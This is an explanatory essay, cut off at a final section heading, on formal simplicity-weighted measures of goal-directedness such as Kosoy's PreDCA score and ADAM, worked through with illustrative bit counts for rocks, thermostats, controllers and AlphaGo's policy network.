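# What simplicity-weighted goal ascription says about rocks, thermostats, idle agents and humans

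## How can a goal be ascribed by its simplicity and by how well it is achieved?

Simplicity-weighted goal ascription uses a system's behaviour to decide whether it has a goal and what that goal is. A candidate goal gains credit for being short to describe, and more credit if the system achieves it better than most other ways of behaving would. For a strong chess player, winning is a good candidate because it is short to describe once the rules of chess are given, and because hardly any haphazard way of moving the pieces wins.

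The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett held that we are entitled to treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour better, or with less effort, than physics or engineering would. He gave no formula for "better", but Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed several. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg took a related approach, comparing two explanations of the same behaviour, one with a goal and one without.

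Formulas of this kind need test cases. Kosoy has suggested that intuitions play roughly the same role in philosophy as experimental data do in science, so a definition should agree with them at least in the simple and obvious cases. Most people are sure that a rock wants nothing and that a person wants something, but they are less sure about a thermostat or an agent that sits still. Whether the formulas agree with these intuitions depends on choices that look like minor technical details, so those choices come first.

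### Any behaviour fits some goal

A goal can be represented formally by a utility function U, which gives a number to every outcome, or to every history of what the system saw and did. Checking whether a system does as well as anything could on some U does not distinguish between systems, because every system does. For any behaviour, one can write down a utility function, here called the exact-imitation utility, that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, pointed out that a system is optimal for its own exact-imitation utility whatever it believes about the world, so asking about its beliefs does not help. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued from similar reasoning that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal, a conclusion that Kosoy rejects.

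The proposed solution is to penalise complicated goals. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gave an example in which Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a large and varied basket of produce. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her choices perfectly, but it contains a lot of information. "Pick red things" also fits and is much shorter. Penalising complexity favours the shorter goal, much as it discourages overfitting when a curve is fitted to data.

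### The formulas

We need three more terms to state the remedy mathematically. A policy is a rule that gives the system's next action for every history of observations and actions. The description length of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A baseline is a probability distribution over alternative policies, against which we compare the system.

Kosoy put these together in a proposal called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, which was a plan for an AI that would find its user among the agents that could have prevented it from existing, infer that user's utility function from past behaviour, and act on it. Kosoy later renamed the plan Physicalist Superimitation. Its first formula is a performance score for a system G on a utility function U:

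g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[ a policy from the baseline does at least as well on U as G does ]

If one baseline policy in 1,024 matches the system, g is 10 bits, and if every policy matches it, the probability is 1 and g is zero. The formula comes from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the framework PreDCA is based on. The original version uses a loss function, where lower is better, so its inequality is reversed.

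The second formula gives the probability that U is the system's goal:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ a policy from the baseline does at least as well on U as G does ]

The numerator halves with every extra bit needed to describe the goal. The denominator is small when the system's performance is hard to match, which makes the result large. The division has a rough Bayesian justification. Suppose someone drew the system from the baseline and kept it only because it cleared a certain bar on U. The fewer policies clear the bar, the more likely it is that the one kept would be the one we see. The justification is only rough because the bar is set at the observed system's own performance, whereas a proper likelihood would fix it in advance.

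Since 1 divided by that probability is 2 to the power g, the right-hand side is just 2^(g − K(U)). The exponent is the third formula, the agency score:

agency score = g(G|U) − K(U), for the U that makes it largest

The most probable goal is therefore also the one that determines the agency score, and each bit of advantage over another goal doubles its odds relative to that goal. A goal is worth ascribing only if it accounts for more bits of performance than are needed to state it.

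### Costs for the worked cases

No program can compute K exactly for every object. The best we can do is find a short program that describes the object and hope that no shorter one exists, so the cases below use assumed round values for K.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Length of a run | 100 steps |
| Choice among four actions | 2 bits a step, 200 bits a run |
| Constant policy ("always do the same thing") | 10 bits |
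| Constant utility ("everything is equally good") | 3 bits |
| One-clause goal ("pick red things") | 12 bits |

The individual figures deserve little trust because description length depends on the programming language. Changing the language can shift every K by up to a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For example, Alice's goal is shorter to describe in a language with a built-in word for "red". Differences of a few bits are therefore not meaningful. A gap of a hundred bits is better evidence, and a gap that keeps widening as the run gets longer is the best evidence, because no constant can offset it.

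The constant utility sets a lower bound on the agency score. If every outcome is equally good, every policy does at least as well as the system, so g is 0 and the score is 0 − 3 = −3 for any system and any baseline. Since the agency score uses the U that scores highest, no system can score below −3. A system scores near zero when no goal explains anything about it. A particular goal can score far below −3, but then the hypothesis that the system is indifferent between outcomes scores higher.

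### Alice again, with numbers

Soto's example has no numbers, but we can add some. Suppose the basket holds plenty of each of 64 kinds of produce, only the four kinds Alice took are red, and the baseline picks at random. A random pick is red one time in 16, so each red pick contributes 4 bits and four red picks give a g of 16. Subtracting 12 bits for the goal's complexity gives "pick red things" a score of 4.

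The exact list does better on performance than the natural goal. A random pick matches a given kind one time in 64, so each match is worth 6 bits and four matches give a g of 24. K is the length of the shortest description, which here is "red things, in this order". That takes 12 bits for the redness, 2 for each of the four picks among four red kinds, and perhaps 2 for the instruction "reward exactly this", or 22 in all. The list therefore scores 2, against 4 for the natural goal. Spelling out the four kinds at 6 bits each would take 24 bits plus the same 2 for the instruction, for a score of −2.

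More shopping does not separate "pick red things" from the list. After ten picks, all red, "pick red things" has a g of 40 and scores 28. The list has a g of 60 and a complexity of 12 + 20 + 2 = 34, so it scores 26. Both scores have grown a great deal, but the gap is still the 2 bits needed for the instruction, which is well within the noise. The complexity penalty has not separated the two as the story led us to expect, because whatever makes the goal short also makes the list shorter, and the list gets a higher g for matching every detail.

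### The choice of baseline

The problem comes from the comparison with random behaviour. Random picking is an instance of the uniform baseline, in which every action is equally likely at every step. Under this baseline, any exact run of 100 steps with four possible actions at each step has a probability of 2^(−200), however regular the run is. Regularity makes the exact-imitation utility simple to describe but doesn't change its g, so a regular system scores very well for doing exactly what it does.

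The problem gets worse with time. Suppose that a long but finite program reproduces everything a person's brain would do. Each further action the person takes adds 2 bits to g for the utility function "act exactly as this brain would", while the program stays the same length. Eventually g exceeds the penalty for the program's length, and from then on the formula ascribes to the person, with increasing confidence, the goal of being exactly that person.

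The alternative is the simplicity baseline, which gives a policy of description length K a weight of about 2^(−K). *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* leaves the baseline open in the definition of g, but recommends a simplicity prior for it. The policies that do at least as well as the system's own include that policy itself, so their total weight is at least about 2^(−K(policy)). Therefore g can't exceed K(policy) by more than a constant, whatever the utility function. The exact-imitation utility function has a description length of about K(policy), since it has to contain the policy, so its score is about zero or slightly below.

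For a goal to do better than that, it must be much shorter than any policy that achieves it. For example, a walker crosses a particular maze in total darkness in 100 steps, each north, south, east or west, and a light comes on at the exit. We assume that the walker's route takes 60 bits to describe, that no shorter program gets through, and that random steps get through once in 2^70 attempts. The goal "see the exit light" takes one clause to state.

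| Utility function | K(U) | g, uniform | Score, uniform | g, simplicity | Score, simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| See the exit light | 12 | 70 | 58 | about 60 | about 48 |
| Exact imitation | 62 | 200 | 138 | about 60 | about −2 |

Both baselines give the walker a high agency score, but they lead to different goals. Under the uniform baseline, following the exact route beats reaching the exit by 80 bits. Changing only the baseline, to the simplicity baseline, puts reaching the exit ahead by 50 bits. These margins are far too large to be due to the choice of programming language, as long as the language is a reasonable one.

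Alice gains less from the change than the walker does. "Always take a strawberry" is a constant policy that satisfies "pick red things" perfectly and takes 10 bits to describe, or slightly more because there are so many kinds to choose from. Her g on that goal can hardly exceed the policy's length, so subtracting the 12 bits for the goal leaves a score close to zero. Under the simplicity baseline, a person gets no credit for achieving what a trivial rule would also achieve, even if the goal is sensible and the person plainly has it.

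### An earlier definition and an objection to it

Before PreDCA, Kosoy had proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that has no crowd in it at all. It asks how complicated a policy has to be to match the system. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ (the beliefs about the environment that we ascribe to the system) such that every policy π′ which does at least as well as π, by the lights of U and ζ, satisfies

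K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) is a relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the ascribed beliefs differ from ζ₀, a prior that favours simple environments. The term is needed because beliefs can be as contrived as goals. Without it, one could explain any behaviour by supposing the system believes that acting even slightly differently would lead to disaster. Kosoy also gave a version whose complexity measure takes computing time and memory into account.

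A questioner objected that a simplicity requirement doesn't seem to rule out the exact-imitation construction, which takes any deterministic policy and rewards the system only if it has so far done exactly what that policy would do. This reward function is only slightly more complex than the policy itself, so every such policy seems to be optimising some reward that is almost as simple as the policy.

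Kosoy replied that even the minimal overhead is very large under this definition. The contrived reward is about as complex as the policy, which leaves g near 0. A high g requires the policy to be far more complex than the reward that justifies it, so the "overhead" has to be substantially negative. The questioner then asked how the policy could ever be much more complex than the reward, since any trick that compresses the reward would also compress the policy through the same wrapper. Kosoy answered that it could not be for the contrived reward but could be for other rewards, which is why the definition can exclude the contrived one.

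I think the arithmetic shows that the reply succeeds against the objection as stated. In the maze, the policy takes 60 bits to describe. The exact-imitation utility takes 62 bits, a difference of −2, while the exit goal takes only 12, a difference of 48.

### ADAM

The most developed version appears in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* under the name ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. Kosoy described it as tentative. For a policy π it is

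g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π. M is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, and it stands for the system's beliefs: each M comes with a prior that gives more weight to environments with short programs in that language. K(U, M) is the cost of describing the goal and the beliefs together. The first term is large if only complicated policies do as well as π, and the second keeps the interpretation from being contrived. (The letter g here already includes the deduction for the goal, so it corresponds to PreDCA's agency score and not to PreDCA's g.)

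Kosoy listed some easily checked properties of ADAM. It is infinite for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run. AIXI weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and maximises expected reward. For any policy π that a computer can run, ADAM is at most about K(π), so Kosoy interprets it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high values, and changing the reference language in which K is measured changes the value by at most a constant.

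ADAM is a close relative of the PreDCA score with a simplicity baseline. Kosoy considered a variant that replaces the shortest matching policy with the probability of drawing a matching policy at random from a simplicity prior. That variant can never be much larger than ADAM, since the shortest matching policy alone contributes 2^(−K) to the probability. It could be smaller if very many longer policies also match, because their weights add to the probability. Whether the two always agree up to a constant was an open problem in the article, and Kosoy slightly preferred ADAM because more of its properties were known.

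Subtracting the description length of beliefs changes the result for the walker in the dark. The 48 bits came from measuring success in the actual maze, so the walker got credit for a route that fits that maze and few others. ADAM also subtracts the length of a prior that expects such a maze. If the maze and the goal together took much less than 60 bits to describe, a short program could search the maze for a route, and the route would have a shorter description than the 60 bits stipulated. So describing the maze must take about 48 bits or more, and subtracting them removes nearly the whole score. Under ADAM, the walker is therefore following a memorised list of turns that happens to end at an exit, whereas the score without the subtraction describes a capable agent who knows the way.

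## Do the criteria say that a rock wants to stay where it is?

To apply the formulas to a rock, we must first describe it as something that acts. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the rock can stay, roll left, roll right or roll forward, and that it stays every time. The obvious goal to test is "stay put", which is one clause long and so takes 12 bits to state.

### With the uniform baseline

Four actions over 100 steps give 4^100, or 2^200, possible action records. Only one of them does as well on "stay put" as the rock does, so g is 200 and the score is 200 − 12 = 188 bits. The walker who crossed a dark maze scored at most 138 under the same baseline, so the rock counts as more strongly agentic. Each further step adds 2 bits, so a rock observed once a second for a day scores 172,788 bits.

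This is because "stay put" is the rock's exact-imitation utility, which takes 10 bits to describe the policy and 2 more for the instruction to reward exactly that policy. The uniform baseline favours regular behaviour, and hardly any behaviour is more regular than a rock's. If a four-sided die picked each action, the record of actions would take about 200 bits to describe, and exact imitation would score about −2.

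The complexity penalty doesn't stop the criteria from ascribing goals to inert objects, although it seems designed to. It does rule out the goal of being exactly this table, which a table achieves perfectly, because describing the table down to the last scratch might take a million bits, far more than the table could score by standing still for 100 steps. But the goal "stay put" fits the table equally well and takes only 12 bits to describe, so the table scores 188, like the rock.

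### With the simplicity baseline

Under this baseline, g can't exceed K(policy) by more than a constant, and K(policy) for "always stay" is only 10 bits. This bound holds for every utility function, so we don't have to search for a goal that would make the rock count as an agent. The bound also stays the same however long we watch, because the program "always stay" doesn't get longer.

Even 10 bits is slightly too high, because other programs, such as "stay for 500 steps, then roll", also keep still throughout the run, and their weights add to the probability. If their combined weight equals that of "always stay", g drops to 9 bits.

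| Utility function | K(U) | g, uniform | Score, uniform | g, simplicity | Score, simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Never roll left | 12 | 41.5 | 29.5 | at most 8.4 | at most −3.6 |
| Stay put | 12 | 200 | 188 | at most 10 | at most −2 |

A score of −2 means that describing the goal takes 2 more bits than describing the behaviour it would explain. "It always stays" takes 10 bits and "it wants to always stay" takes 12, but the longer description adds no predictions. By these criteria, the rock therefore has no goal worth ascribing, including the goal of staying put.

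PreDCA's formula for the probability of a goal can hide that difference. It only compares goals with one another, so some goal always ranks highest, even for a rock. Here "stay put" is up to twice as probable as the constant utility, whereas under the uniform baseline the odds were 2^191 to 1. The agency score shows whether the leading goal explains anything, so anyone who uses the probability formula also needs the score.

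The constant utility also shows why the formulas count ties. In words, Soto describes a system's agency as depending on how many policies perform better than its own. Taken literally, this would make the rock a perfect agent. Every policy fully achieves the goal, so the probability of drawing a better policy than the rock's would be zero and g would be infinite. The formula instead counts policies that do at least as well, so the probability is 1 and g is zero.

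A change of programming language can also erase a lead of one bit. Kosoy likewise concluded in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be reasonably stable across languages only for policies with a high score.

Even then, the goal is not fully determined. Kosoy had conjectured that if the same ideal agent is optimal for two goals, the goals must be locally equivalent, meaning that around any given history one is a rescaled version of the other. A reader's question led Kosoy to a counterexample. An agent remains optimal if its goal is changed to assign zero to every future that follows an action the agent never takes. The rock never takes three of its four actions, so nearly everything about its goal would remain undetermined.

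### What else could the rock have done?

Both calculations assumed that the rock could have rolled. In PreDCA, an agent is a program together with a boundary that its inputs and outputs cross. The performance score depends on what would happen if a different program were inside the same boundary. The rock's boundary has outputs only if the person who drew it included them. Without outputs, every program inside the boundary has the same effect, so there is only one possible policy and g is 0 for every goal.

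| Actions the modeller allows | g for "stay put", uniform | Best score, uniform | Best score, simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stay) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 (stay or roll) | 100 | 88 | about −2 |
| 4 | 200 | 188 | about −2 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 988 | about −2 |

The rock is the same in every row. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a degree of fit between a formal model and the system it models, a position close to the view that agency depends on a frame of reference. The uniform column supports this, since a modeller can make the rock as agentic as they like by lengthening the list of things it refrained from doing. The simplicity column is much steadier, because its ceiling depends on the policy the rock follows and hardly at all on how many others it could have followed. (With 1,024 actions it may take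 a few more bits to say which one is "stay", but they lengthen the policy and the goal equally.)

A harder test is to describe the rock more finely, taking the outputs to be the thermal jitter of a single surface atom, sorted into four directions. This record is effectively random and takes about 200 bits to describe, so the score under the uniform baseline falls from 188 to around zero. Under the simplicity baseline the ceiling rises to about 200, but a high score would require the jitter to achieve some short goal that simple policies rarely achieve, and random jitter doesn't. So the score under the simplicity baseline is around zero for both descriptions, while under the uniform baseline the rock counts as an agent when we describe the whole rock but not when we describe one of its atoms.

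The boundary around a human is also hard to draw, though there are at least a few sensible candidates. Kosoy asks whether a human's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or voltages at the surface of the brain, and whether they include inner monologue.

### Which programs does the world run?

Kosoy's physicalist work is meant to take this choice away from the modeller. In the usual framework, somebody has to specify how the physical state of the world translates into a system's observations. Kosoy and Alexander Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that this is about as hard for a computer as for a random clump of dust in space, so the usual framework gives no reason to prefer the computer. They start instead from hypotheses about the whole universe, which cover both the physical facts and the outputs of programs, and they use these to determine which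 programs the universe is running. Kosoy plans to apply ADAM to those programs to detect agents without anyone drawing boundaries by hand.

In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Daniel Filan how to test whether the world is running a program. If the physical world would look different had the program given a different output, the world is running it. If the world would look the same, there is no reason to think so. Some cases fall in between. For example, a program might control a motor inside a hollow rock through a loose wire. When the program outputs "stay", the rock stays, and when it outputs "roll", the rock rolls three times in ten and otherwise stays. The two distributions of outcomes overlap by 0.7, so the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.3. Even if its program only ever outputs "stay", this rock has real alternatives,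 just as an agent that chooses to sit still does.

An ordinary rock has no wire connecting it to a program. If the program "always answer 'stay'" answered "roll" instead, gravity and friction would still hold the rock in place. Nothing suggests that the rock is running this program, so there is no policy to score. One could write a hypothesis in which the rock obeys the program, but the added link would make the hypothesis longer and therefore less probable under a simplicity prior.

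A program that calculates the rock's position from the laws of mechanics is a better candidate, because if its result were different, the rock would be in a different place. The world may well count as running that program. If so, the rock passes the physicalist test, and the verdict depends on the agency score and its baseline after all.

Another difficulty, especially for objects like rocks, is that the test can show that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might always reveal small-scale features that depend on further programs. We therefore can't rule out that some capable agent's program is running among the atoms of a rock. A detector would presumably have to consider only the programs that definitely run, or it would find possible agents in every rock.

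### Staying and returning

The rock problem also arises in expected-utility theory. If we say that the rock most prefers to sit where it is, or to roll when something bumps it, then it maximises expected utility perfectly. But we chose that preference to match the behaviour, so the preference doesn't help us predict anything.

One possible remedy is to check where a system ends up from different starting points. The researcher Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A rock fails this test because it stays wherever someone puts it, so its target set is no smaller than the set of places it could start from. If we push it a metre to the left, it doesn't come back. *Discovering Agents* uses a similar criterion, based on whether a system would adapt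 if its actions had different effects. A rock would not, though it may happen to be optimal for some outcome.

The push rules out the goal "be at this spot" but not "never move of your own accord", which is what "stay put" amounted to in the calculation above.

Flint's definition also needs a way to measure how small the target set is, and many configuration spaces have no natural measure of size. The probability that the system ends up in the target is a poor measure, because a good optimiser makes its target likely, so the best optimisers would have large targets. We could instead use the probability of reaching the target if the system acted at random, but that is the uniform baseline again. Under that baseline, a complete record of staying still has probability 2^(−200), and the rock hits that target every time.

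### The falling stone

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss Dennett's example of a stone that follows a parabola as it falls. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes this path rather than another, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. The Newtonian account describes the stone as what the paper calls a device, a system that maps inputs directly to outputs without a goal in between.

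The ideal agent in *Agents and Devices* chooses at random among equally good actions, so a goal that leaves several options open predicts each choice less well. Suppose that "reach the ground" leaves two equally good moves at every step. Stating the goal takes 12 bits, and recording which move the stone made takes 1 bit per step, for a total of 112 bits over 100 steps. The device description, which consists of Newton's laws and the stone's starting speed and direction, might take 40 bits and need nothing after that. The goal description is shorter for the first 27 steps, so a brief look at a falling stone would not be enough to decide between the two. After step 28 the device description is shorter, and the difference grows by 1 bit per step.

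This goal also fails under Kosoy's score with the simplicity baseline, but for a different reason. The constant policy "always move down" reaches the ground, so g is at most about 10 and the score is at most about −2.

A better choice of goal does predict the parabola. A thrown stone takes the path with the least action of all those that join two points in a given time, where action is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the whole flight. The goal "minimise the action" fits the stone's path perfectly and allows no other. It is also about as long as Newton's laws, since a short derivation leads from either to the other. If the policy and the goal each take about 40 bits, the goal scores about zero under the simplicity baseline, because it describes the stone correctly but no more briefly than the physics does. The same goal scores 160 under the uniform baseline.

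## Is a thermostat an agent under these criteria?

Unlike a rock, a thermostat responds to its surroundings, and its responses keep a room near a chosen temperature. Yet many people hesitate to say that a thermostat wants anything. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some authors count thermostats as agents, while others hold that thermostats only behave in some ways as if they were. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example of a simple reflex agent, the most basic of the five kinds in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classification, whereas *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it below the minimum for being an agent because it does little more than compare the temperature with a setpoint.

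### McCarthy's thermostat and Dennett's

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made the thermostat a standard example. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued, partly as a provocation, that even a machine this simple has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but no opinions about unrelated subjects such as the weather.

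According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but only modestly useful, since we understand the device well without them. It becomes more useful when we consider thermostats as a class, because they measure temperature in many different ways and the same beliefs fit them all. But the rule "heat when the room is too cold" also applies whether the device contains a metal strip or a microchip, so this isn't an argument for ascribing goals in particular.

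*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares the thermostat with a lectern. We could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but, as with the rock, we would be choosing its beliefs and desires to fit its behaviour. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for agency, although Dennett considered it about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and switch.

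Dennett later described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain an intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("make sure the temperature is close to the setting").

### An on-off thermostat over 100 steps

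Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature at each of 100 steps and turns the heater on or off. It has 128 possible settings, so stating the one in use takes 7 bits. The rest of the rule for switching the heater takes 18 bits, for a total of 25. The goal of keeping the temperature as close as possible to the setting takes 20 bits plus the same 7, for a total of 27.

A choice of two actions at each of 100 steps gives 2^100 possible sequences. If every step has exactly one right action, only one sequence does as well as the thermostat's, so g is 100 under the uniform baseline and the score is 100 − 27 = 73. Under the simplicity baseline, the length of the thermostat's policy limits g to about 25, so the score is at most about −2.

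The score drops below 73 if some mistakes do no harm. Suppose the goal is only to stay within a degree of the setting, and on 60 of the 100 steps the room stays in that range whichever way the switch goes. Only the other 40 steps count, so g is 40. If this goal also takes 27 bits, its score is 40 − 27 = 13. The exact-imitation utility, which takes 25 + 2 = 27 bits, still scores 73, so under the uniform baseline it again scores higher than the natural goal, here by 60 bits.

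The temperature setting makes no difference under the simplicity baseline, because it appears in both the rule and the goal. A dial about a thousand times finer would add 10 bits to each, making the rule 35 bits and the goal 37, so the difference would still be −2. The same is true of a weekly schedule with a separate setting for each of its 168 hours, which adds 1,169 bits to both the rule and the goal. So more elaborate instructions from the owner don't make the thermostat more of an agent. Under the uniform baseline, the bits don't cancel, because g stays at 100 while the goal gets longer. The finer dial lowers the score from 73 to 63.

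The comparison between agents and devices gives a similar result. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between agent and device descriptions, then use Bayes' rule to update on the behaviour. If we weight each description by 2 to the power of minus its length, and both predict every action, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the device, because its rule is 2 bits shorter than the agent's goal. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 20%, however long we watch. In a programming language that made the goal 2 bits shorter than the rule, it would be 80%.

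This balance depends on the goal determining every choice, which "reach the ground" did not do for the falling stone. If the goal is only to stay within a degree of the setting, either action is fine at 60 of the steps, and specifying the action takes 1 bit each time. The agent description then takes 27 + 60 = 87 bits, against 25 for the device description. The thermostat is clearly a device under this looser goal, but it is a borderline case if its goal is to get as close as possible to the setting.

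### Faulty thermostats

A thermostat stuck on "off" is formally the same as a rock that can only stay or roll, so it scores 88 under the uniform baseline. The broken thermostat therefore counts as more of an agent than the working one, which scores 73. Under the simplicity baseline, both thermostats score at most about −2.

McCarthy wanted to keep saying that a thermostat knows whether the room is too cold even after its wires to the furnace have been cut, since this might help someone repair it. With the wires cut, no policy affects the temperature, so g is 0 and the goal of warming the room has a performance score of −27. ADAM comes closer to McCarthy's view because it evaluates a policy relative to the beliefs we ascribe to the system, and the thermostat's switching still makes sense if we ascribe to it the belief that the wires are intact. Cutting the wires therefore doesn't change its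 ADAM value, which was already low.

If someone wires a thermostat backwards, it heats the room when the room is warm and stops when it is cold. Its rule is as long as before, but every policy does at least as well at keeping the room near the setting, so the score for that goal is −27. The goal of keeping the room far from the setting also takes about 27 bits, and under the uniform baseline it scores 73. By these formulas, the device is an ordinary thermostat with the opposite goal, though an engineer would see an installation error. The formulas don't include the device's intended purpose, whereas in *Discovering Agents* the verdict depends on whether we count the design process as part of the system.

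A short record might not reveal that the thermostat is wired backwards. In a cold house, it leaves the heater off, the room gets colder, and the heater stays off, as it would if the switch were stuck. Holding a candle under the sensor would reveal the difference, because the backwards thermostat would then turn the heater on. Kosoy's formulas can distinguish the two faults because they apply to whole policies, which also cover situations that never arise. The comparison between agents and devices uses only observed behaviour, so it can't distinguish them unless the record includes the sensor getting warm.

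### Controllers with longer rules

None of these faults raises the score under the simplicity baseline, because none of them makes the rule much longer than the goal. Better controllers can. Many industrial heaters use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which sets the heater's power by the formula

power = a × error + b × (sum of past errors) + c × (rate of change of the error)

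where the error is the setting minus the current temperature. Suppose the formula takes 33 bits, the three constants a, b and c take 5 bits each and the setting takes 7, for a total of 55. The goal of staying as close as possible to the setting still takes 27 bits. If no shorter rule does as well, the score can be as high as 28. For the looser goal of staying within a degree, the simple on-off rule may do just as well, which would bring the limit back down to −2. The PID controller only gets credit for its longer rule if the goal is demanding enough to need it.

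A more advanced controller might simulate the house and choose the heating plan with the best predicted result. Suppose its model of the walls, sunshine and occupants' habits takes 300 bits, its planning routine 40 and its goal 27, for a total of 367. If no shorter rule keeps the house as close to the setting, the score can reach 340, which is the total minus the 27 bits for the goal. ADAM would also subtract about 300 bits for the beliefs about the house, leaving 40.

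| Controller | Shortest rule that does as well (bits) | Goal (bits) | Highest possible score, simplicity baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck off | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| On-off thermostat | 25 | 27 | −2 |
| On-off thermostat wired backwards | 25 | 27 | −2 |
| PID controller in a house | 55 | 27 | 28 |
| Planning controller in a house | 367 | 27 | 340 |
| Planning controller in a small shed | 25 | 27 | −2 |

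The last row assumes that the shed is so easy to heat that an on-off thermostat would do just as well. The planning controller is the same as in the house, but its score falls from up to 340 to at most −2. The score depends on the shortest rule that would achieve the same result, regardless of the mechanism the controller actually uses.

Dennett also imagined improving a thermostat step by step. It could have an eye to see shivering occupants, an ear so people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Suppose the goal of keeping the occupants comfortable at a reasonable cost takes 40 bits, and each of these five additions lengthens the shortest adequate rule by 30 bits. After the first addition, the rule takes 55 bits and the score can reach 15. After the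 fifth, the rule takes 175 bits and the score can reach 135. Dennett saw "no magic moment" at which such a device starts to represent the world, and the steady rise in the maximum score doesn't mark one either.

McCarthy's own heating system needed an improvement of this kind. The upstairs of his house was too hot because a stuck valve kept the controller from turning off the hot water. The family turned everything off, let the house cool and then let both floors warm up together. A controller that detected the failure and did the same would need a longer rule but would have the same goal.

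The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a similar test in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. He replaced the thermostat's goal of keeping a room near 68 degrees with the rule that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. This one mechanism explains everything the goal was supposed to explain, so he concluded that we should reject the goal. An animal looking for food may run, climb, dig or keep still in response to many sights, smells and sounds. No single mechanism covers all of this behavior, but the goal of getting food does, and it lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow. The goal therefore has a shorter description than a rule that lists the animal's responses.

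### AlphaGo's policy network

Bennett counted mechanisms, whereas the formulas count bits, so they can give different results when a single mechanism is very complicated. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an example. It proposes a move directly from the board position, without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that it plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's search. The network is as reactive as a thermostat, but describing it mechanically takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

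Suppose a network of this kind has a million weights of 16 bits each, and the rules of Go together with the goal of winning take 1,000 bits. Listing the weights would take 16 million bits, so the score would be almost 16 million if there were no shorter description. But a program that trains the network and then runs it also counts as a description, and it may be much shorter. If that program takes 400,000 bits, the score can be at most 399,000. A short program that searched every possible game would lower this limit much further if computing time were ignored. Even so, the contrast with the thermostat shows that a system can be purely reactive and still have a goal much shorter than its rule.

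The comparison between agents and devices complicates this example, because the goal of winning doesn't predict every move. There are often several good moves, and the network sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent description needs another 5 bits for each move, it is shorter than the device description only for the first 79,800 moves, or about 800 games with 100 moves by the network in each. A longer record could therefore change the network's classification from clear agent to device, even though it played no differently. Kosoy's score avoids this problem because it measures how hard the network's performance is to match and doesn't require the goal to predict each move.

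### Is a score near zero a failure to decide?

The result for the thermostat is −2, a margin that a change of programming language could reverse. One could object that the criteria therefore fail where we most needed their help, since we were already unsure about the thermostat. But Dennett expected a borderline case here. He thought that thermostats and people differ only in degree, although the degree is very great. On that view, a criterion that confidently called the thermostat an agent would be more suspicious than one that left it in doubt. Under these criteria, a demanding goal that no short rule can achieve would settle the question.

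However, a score of −2 puts the thermostat at the bottom of the scale with the rock, which also scores about −2. No system can score below −3. This placement fits Bennett's view better than Dennett's. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) accepted that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, but thought that some things, including thermostats, still fall off the bottom of the scale.

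McCarthy's approach distinguishes a thermostat from a rock. He preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as would account for a system's behaviour and changes of state. A rock that never changes needs none, while his thermostat needs three. The agency score is the same for both. The thermostat's rule takes 25 bits and the rock's takes 10, but the thermostat's goal is also 15 bits longer, so the difference cancels in the subtraction.

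## Does ruling out rocks also rule out capable agents with short programs?

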